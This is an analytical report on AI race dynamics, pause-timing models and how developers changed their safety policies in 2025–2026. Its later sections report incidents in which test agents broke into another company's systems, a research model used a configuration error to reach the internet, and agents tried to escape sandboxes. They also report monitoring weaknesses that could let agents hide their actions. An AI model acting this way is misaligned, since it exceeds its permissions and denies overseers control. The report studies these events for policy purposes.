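| 0.12 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 | Levels off after rising by 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Levels off after rising by 1 |

After ten periods the first three rows look almost the same. A government that watched only capability would struggle to tell whether its rules would work.

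Small losses at each step can together determine whether capacity stops growing. If k would be 0.30 without losses, four steps that each pass on 70% reduce it to 0.072, which is too low to stop the growth. Eliminating one of the losses raises k to 0.103, which is just enough for capacity to level off, but only after it has risen by about 34 times the initial gap.

According to WillPetillo and colleagues, the other variables change only the timing and the level at which capability stops growing. But that level matters a great deal if some capabilities are dangerous. Suppose capability starts at 0.5 on their scale, where 1 is full AGI, and k is 0.12. With an initial gap of 0.05, capability levels off at 0.75. With a gap of 0.2, it would pass 1 before the limiter caught up.

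Delay can also change the outcome. If regulators respond to the gap as it was some time ago, the gap in these equations settles only if the delay is shorter than 1/r, or ten periods here. With a longer delay, a weak response lets the gap keep growing, and a strong one overshoots and produces ever wider swings. Even with a delay of five periods, k has to be between 0.10 and about 0.25 for the gap to settle. Faster regulation may therefore help more than stricter regulation, at least while delays are long.

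### When a year's pause helps most

A pause stops capability from growing while safety research continues. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates when a 12-month pause would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the same period as Gan's race model in the previous section, but it follows a single path of development and includes a rival only as a limit on how long the developer can wait.

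Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months at full speed. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so F takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs:

hazard = [h(F) + g(F) × F′] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger system. It depends on how much capability increases, so spreading the same increase over more months doesn't reduce it. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. At the usual level of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, and each month's growth reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

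Extra computing power for safety research has diminishing returns. Moving all computing power into safety research would multiply its share by 20, but researchers would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Gan compares the same pause at different dates. During the pause, the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety, and researchers learn 2.16 times as fast as usual.

At full speed, the hazards add up to 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the pause comes at the beginning, safety knowledge grows by 12 × 0.086 × 2.16, or about 2.23. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−2.23), or 0.108, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.149. The pause itself adds a hazard of only 0.011, because the first system isn't very dangerous. The total of 0.160 corresponds to a 15% chance of catastrophe.

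This assumes that the developer then follows its original path exactly a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, the developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half.

A later pause helps less because less danger lies ahead for the new knowledge to reduce, and because the developer spends the year of the pause with a more dangerous system. A pause that starts in month 16.7 or later increases the risk. If the developer uses the spare computing power to serve customers instead of for safety research, this threshold moves up to month 14.8.

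Waiting could still make sense if safety research becomes more productive with better AI, or if what researchers learn from early systems doesn't apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
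|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even when both are true, pausing immediately is only about three percentage points worse than pausing at the best time. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start the pause in the last row moves to month 26, and pausing immediately is about six points worse. In these scenarios, pausing somewhat too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing much too late.

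The public-response loop in the AI Safety Camp model produces regulation only after harm has occurred. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A government that needed a year or two to respond to the first serious incidents would probably act after the best time to pause.

### Limits on danger and delay

Some proposed regulations would cap the monthly risk instead of ordering a pause. Gan asks whether a government could promise both that cap and a delay of no more than 12 months, when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

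The scenario's hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even with all the computing power, researchers would need at least 17 months to learn enough, and they would have 30 (the original 18 plus the 12 of delay). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

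Gan finds a policy that works down to 69%. Under this policy, the developer spends a year entirely on safety, then resumes its original path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed.

A ceiling can also increase the chance of catastrophe. Suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed and full speed still carries a 75% risk. To stay below the ceiling, the developer falls as much as 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points because the risk, though lower in any one month, lasts for many more months.

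If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, as in Gan's race model. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the beginning still lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit depends on the assumption that rapid progress is no more dangerous than slow progress through the same stages. If haste causes mistakes, as it did in many of the accident models, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk.

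### What Gan assumes

The 75% risk, the 18 months, the three companies and the roughly one year a rival would need to catch up all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as in Gan's race model. Gan calls these judgements, not estimates. Gan also makes assumptions about how fast computing power grows, how developers divide it, and how much of the danger comes late. The last assumption matters most for timing, because it means much of the danger is still to come after an early pause.

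Gan also takes the productivity of safety research from the example. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of strict safety reviews would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan models that system as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and sets the productivity so that the risk falls to 40%. The model can't provide independent evidence that an early pause works, because Gan built that result into it. It is more useful for comparing dates and policies.

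Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Scaling the hazard down to give a 25% risk at full speed doesn't change the best time to pause, but the same immediate pause would then reduce the risk by 22 points, to about 3%, instead of by 60 points, for the same year of delay.

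The developer in this model also does whatever the rule requires and, like the players in the race models, doesn't learn from experience. The model can therefore help choose the date of a pause, but it can't show whether a company would maintain its standards until then.

### Language models playing AI companies

Another way to simulate competing developers is to have language models play them. In a proof of concept built in 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and a DeepSeek model each play the company that made them. The game also includes the United States and China, whose laws and resources constrain the companies.

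Each turn is a year. The companies can send one another short messages, and each chooses up to two actions without knowing what the others will choose. A company can buy computing power, speed up construction of power plants and data centres, invest money, build influence, publish a narrative, weaken a competitor, or lobby its government. A jury of three language models checks that the choices follow the rules. Other juries then score how well the world is doing and how well each company has behaved, and update the two countries' values.

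The developers ran dozens of three-year games. In some, they added a shock, such as partial nationalisation of American computing power or a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work. Nationalisation led the companies to hoard resources, while the breakthrough made them more open. The world as a whole scored higher in games in which the companies sent messages.

These results are only suggestive. The developers didn't analyse them statistically, and they say three turns are too few to show where competition would settle. Players always told the truth about their actions, which removes one of the main reasons real rivals distrust each other. Players also changed their behaviour with the scoring, showing restraint in the race for computing power when the jury's rating of good behaviour counted for more and gathering resources when a resource-based formula did. This shows that the models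 respond to the rules of the game, but not that companies would behave the same way.

The juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so three of the four companies have a related model on the jury. Some early judges also had trouble with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, a problem that newer models fixed.

The game's list of actions is its biggest limitation for studying how standards erode. A company can't test a system for longer, postpone a release or skip a check. The game also has no stock of unfixed faults, so players can't cut corners on safety.

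*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simpler game that does include this choice. In each round, two companies choose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. An unsafe round earns a company 1.4 more than a safe one, whatever its rival does, so its only reason for caution is the risk of developing unsafely. Leading language models played more extreme and less varied strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use a language model as a stand-in for a company's managers.

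Experiments with human players provide more direct evidence about competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Their attitude to risk alone didn't explain their choices. The result supports Stafford and colleagues' idea of the reckless laggard, although people playing a short game have far less to lose than a company does.

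### Few models combine competition with eroding safety

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in designing AI regulation and recommends system dynamics as one way to test rules before adopting them. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) says that no major governance framework systematically simulates the effects of its own rules.

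Existing models cover different parts of the problem. A RAND model simulates competition over AGI between a leading economy and a follower to find out when a temporary lead becomes permanent. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, use of AI, hardware and sometimes capital, but not in safety. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how public trust and controversies over AI affect each other when governments use AI. Its model could fill in part of the AI Safety Camp model's response layer, but it has no competing developers.

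Gan's race model comes closest to combining competition with safety, since it includes several labs and growing stocks of capability and safety knowledge. When safety research improves or a rule raises safety spending, the labs speed up, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original speed, but only to 66% after they sped up.

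In the same model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capability, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also benefit.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster. Better safety work could still lower the risk.

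Each lab in Gan's model chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't react to quiet years or near misses. No published simulation seems to combine competing AI developers, a backlog of unfixed hazards and launch standards that slip when nothing goes wrong. The two-developer example in the previous section combines all three, but it uses round numbers. A realistic version would need data on how long developers test each system, how many known problems remain at release, and what developers change after an incident.

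## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

AI developers publish little of the data that a system-dynamics model of safety erosion would need. They do publish safety policies, and in 2026 some announced pauses and delays after their systems caused trouble. Together with press reports, these policies and announcements give a partial record of when standards loosened or tightened.

### Policies that refer to rivals

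OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

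A reasonable argument for this clause is that people who want to misuse a model will look for the least protected one, so once a rival has released such a model, strict safeguards elsewhere prevent less harm. But the clause gives the least careful developer some influence over OpenAI's standards. On the scale of the worked model, if OpenAI had a launch standard of 0.5 and a rival released at 0.3, OpenAI could drop almost to 0.3 and still be the more careful of the two. The duty to announce the change protects against what happened at NASA, where the standard for O-rings moved for years without anyone announcing it.

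In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when its rivals' capabilities are public, keeping only as much safety as its lead allows.

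Policies describe what a company may do, so they are weak evidence of how carefully it tests any particular model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, and that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to its sources. The sources also said that some testers had less than a week with o3, a later model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

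OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, and a week of automated tests could find more than a month of manual ones. But automated tests check for problems somebody has already thought of, and the two-month discovery suggests that testers also need time to explore. No developer seems to have published a fair comparison, which would count the serious problems each method finds in the same model.

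### Pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. Anthropic found its cases when staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. Google's cases dated from May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Several near misses had therefore occurred during the apparently quiet spring without outsiders knowing.

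OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

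On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations made sense because they had caused the incidents, but it also meant losing information about what the models could do. NASA had a similar problem with the air-pressure check on the Shuttle's joints, which could damage the seals it was supposed to test.

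By September the companies were discussing an industry-wide slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. The next day, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

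Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei warned that a similar, more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he told every developer to act as if the incident had happened to them. People in Tinsley and colleagues' experiments responded the same way when a near miss looked like a disaster that had almost happened.

Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match it.

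On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now bars internet access during training.

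In Madsen and Desai's research on rocket launches, organisations kept much of what they learned from failures. A network block can help preserve a lesson because it keeps working after people stop worrying. But outsiders cannot yet be sure how well OpenAI's repairs work. In October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

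During that pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. This is probably the best evidence in the record of a higher launch standard. OpenAI acted on its own staff's findings before the model could cause an accident among customers, whereas managers overruled the engineers before the Challenger launch.

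### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

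If so, Anthropic was behaving differently from the organisations in the complacency loop, which tighten their standards only after something goes wrong. However, the summer's incidents were only a few months old, and Amodei had cited one of them as a reason to slow down. A similar delay after two uneventful years would be much stronger evidence that the company no longer needs an accident to make it slow down.

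Anthropic made other changes at the same time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models, and limited its own staff's use of one while testing continued.

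The staff moves may matter more than the delay because they provide the spare hours an organisation needs to escape a capability trap. They also slow Anthropic's capability research somewhat, so the change is harder to dismiss as just a public statement.

Six weeks is still short given how fast the company was moving. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a METR review which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued except for a six-week stop in all capability work, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had at the old pace. The actual delay was less than a full stop, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects.

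In Gan's pause model, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Under the same equations, a six-week pause would cut it to about 66%, if the developer moves all the computing power it uses for capabilities work to safety research during the pause.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, researchers can study the model, and it can help with safety and security work if it is safe to use inside the company. Amodei wants the law to require something similar of every leading developer, with a wait of 60 to 90 days that regulators could extend.

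In an invented example, a developer finishes a stronger model every ten weeks, and each one lets researchers work 20% faster than the last. A 14-day wait means researchers use the older model for two weeks out of every ten, which slows capability research by about 3%. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would nearly always be at least one model behind, and capability research would slow by 14% to 21%. The voluntary 14-day wait mainly provides time to look for problems, while the longer legal wait would also slow the race noticeably.

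On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed those of people. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The threshold would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued on 22 November for shared measures of progress and for agreement on what monitoring each threshold requires.

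OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and gave this as a reason for common standards. Such standards would work much like the shared minimum in the two-developer example. Any developer can calculate perplexity, but the result depends on the text used, so the companies would first have to agree on a common test. A model with low perplexity may also fail to stay within its instructions.

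### The argument from past disasters

In September 2026, while these events were still unfolding, Barkett and colleagues argued that four mechanisms from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters were now operating in AI development.

They call the first "production pressure." Developers who want to be first come to see safety work as something that slows them down, and people who argue for caution have to prove their case. The April 2025 clause, the reports of shorter testing, and OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its pause are consistent with this.

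The second mechanism is false assurance from earlier success. Developers take a model's good test results and uneventful release as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to demand more of the next model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Boeing argued that the 737 MAX's flight-control software had already worked well on a military tanker, although the two systems differed in important ways. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument when it uses an older model's record to justify releasing one with new abilities.

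The third is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how an organisation's ordinary divisions stop information from reaching the people who need it. Safety researchers may document a problem without having the authority to delay a release. Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that the companies had put products before safety. These accounts are valuable because outsiders rarely see internal reviews, but people who leave over safety are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, since the researchers' concerns reached somebody who could act on them.

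The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, AI developers do much of the checking themselves. They write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed. "Erosion" may be the wrong word for AI, which had little independent oversight to begin with.

Barkett and colleagues worry more about AI than about the older cases, for several reasons. NASA drifted despite having mature procedures, and Boeing did so despite five decades of experience with the 737. Most leading AI companies are about ten years old or younger, and their systems are harder to inspect than a physical part such as an O-ring.

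But Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no direct proof that normalisation is happening in AI companies, and that changes in safety policy could equally show organisations learning under difficult conditions. They acknowledge that failures in AI are harder to define and measure than failures in machinery. AI developers also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when the organisation stays the same. They also treat companies and states as if they worked the same way, which they accept is too simple.

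The models suggest one partial test. If companies are learning, their policies should change after new information about safety. If they are normalising risk, their policies should become more permissive after competitive events. The table applies this test to the events above.

| Date | Change | What it responded to | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival does without safeguards | Competition | Looser |
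| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and Anthropic halts evaluations | Incidents | Tighter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An incident and staff concerns | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining and tries a 14-day wait | A stricter internal standard | Tighter |

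Competition explains the changes that loosened standards, and information about safety explains most of those that tightened them, so companies may be responding to both. But five rows chosen from a busy period are far too few to settle the matter. A proper study would include every revision of every developer's policy, and the people classifying each change would not know what had happened just before it.

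The changes also differ in how easily a company can undo them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the looser rules into their standing policies. Most of the tighter ones were temporary decisions, and the 14-day wait is an experiment. If the temporary measures expired with no further changes, the companies would return to the policies they had before the summer.

Standards loosened before any serious public incident and tightened afterwards, which fits the complacency loop at least as well as it fits normalisation. Showing normalisation would require evidence that people inside the companies had come to regard known problems as acceptable. Public statements rarely contain such evidence, whereas the Challenger investigators could read years of flight reviews.

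### Learning by releasing in stages

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release AI gradually and learn from how people use it, which it calls iterative deployment. A developer gives a new model to a small group, watches for problems, fixes them and then lets more people use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of organisations, and gave only a small number of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

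On this view, loosening a rule after a successful release does not necessarily mean that safety is declining. Developers start with broad precautions because they know little about a new system, and they learn from experience which ones are unnecessary. If companies never relaxed their rules, their safety staff would spend much of their time on harmless problems. Staged release also produces small incidents that people can study before the model reaches everyone, and Cooke's learning loop depends on such incidents.

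However, a first stage without serious incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 10,000 people each use a new model once and nothing serious goes wrong. The true rate of serious incidents could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% upper limit). At that rate, 10 million uses would lead to about 3,000 incidents. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 uses without a serious incident. Even that would only cover the ways the first users happened to use the model.

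Barkett and colleagues therefore support staged release only if a developer needs positive evidence of safety to move to the next stage, and if the people who can stop a release do not answer to those who want to ship it. If each stage follows automatically unless somebody proves that the model is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on those who object, as it did on the engineers who argued against launching Challenger the night before the accident.

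Staged release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened in a test before any public release. The September escape likewise happened during research. Amodei's proposals address this gap by requiring risk assessments when a developer begins training a leading model and when the developer's own staff start using the model.

Learning from use also affects when a slowdown is most useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying these behaviors in them to learning about human psychology from bacteria, and argues that researchers can learn far more from current models. In Gan's model, the best date for a pause can move later under such conditions, but pausing at once is only slightly worse. Amodei's argument therefore supports slowing down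 now more strongly than it counts against an early pause.

### Commercial and political motives

Critics doubt that safety was the main reason for the calls to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards warnings about existential risk as part of Anthropic's marketing and thinks slower frontier development would protect the company's position. Amodei says people have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. An established company can usually afford audits and waiting periods more easily than a new one.

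The timing partly supports the critics. When Altman raised a joint pause in September, OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because so many people were using Astra. A company in that position loses less by delaying its next model. Anthropic announced its own delay 11 days after going public.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. According to the newsletter, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay of more than a month as a business risk in its share prospectus on 26 October, then presented it as leadership on safety once the shares were trading. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two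 more models in early November.

If the newsletter is right about the prospectus, the delay is also more credible. Anthropic had a strong reason to describe it accurately, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, so investors evidently did not see six weeks as a disaster. But Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the essay.

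A company's motives for slowing down matter less if outsiders can check what it does. A verified two-week delay gives researchers the same amount of time whether managers chose it out of fear, to please regulators or to impress investors. Motives do help predict how long a slowdown will last. A company that slowed down because it lacked computing power should speed up when new data centres open, and one that slowed down for its reputation should speed up when the public loses interest.

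Amodei accepts that commercial motives play a part and wants to use them. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a good practice and attracts employees or customers because of it, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. This is a reinforcing loop like the race to release, but it raises standards. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is an example, although OpenAI also had its own reasons after the summer's incidents.

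In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company leading this race also encourages others to develop powerful AI faster. He supports the commitment on evaluators but says neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits would achieve much unless a bad result had consequences. Kroll and colleagues have a similar concern about what they call symbolic compliance, in which organisations carry out safety procedures without asking whether these reduce the danger.

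### Signs that a change will last

A company that has permanently raised its standards and one that is reacting to a bad summer would look much the same in November 2026. They should start to differ after some months without an incident, or when a rival releases a better model.

Much of the necessary information is dates. Developers could record when they finished training a model, when outside evaluators got access, and when staff first used it to build its successor. If Anthropic's 14-day wait shrank by 5% with each new model, it would fall to about eight days after ten models. Anyone with the records could see the decline without waiting for an accident.

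The official wait could also stay at 14 days while more and more work was exempted from it. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Evaluators should count these exemptions from the start, because in the MIT group's simulations waivers began to accumulate only when risk was already rising fast.

A stop rule is harder to judge because it may go unused for years. Useful evidence includes who can invoke it, who can overrule them, and whether a decision to go ahead requires a written answer to objections, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. GPT-6.1 Astra could provide a test. If OpenAI releases it or a successor, the company could publish what the researchers objected to and what changed. A release soon after a competitor's launch, without that explanation, would suggest that the competitor had influenced the decision.

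Incident counts will be a less useful measure of how well agents behave for a while. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found these cases during a broad search that began in July. If the company stops searching, the number of new cases it finds will fall whether or not its agents behave better.

Since its stock-market listing, Anthropic has faced a new pressure to meet analysts' earnings forecasts, which Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. Evaluators could compare how long Anthropic spends on testing in quarters when its revenue is close to the forecast and in quarters when it is comfortably above it.

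All of this may take years to observe. NASA's renewed concern for safety after Challenger lasted several years before it faded, so even if AI developers are careful throughout 2027, that alone would not prove much. An earlier test comes in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if they aren't. If Anthropic starts on time without publishing the standard it applied, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met that standard or just kept to its schedule.
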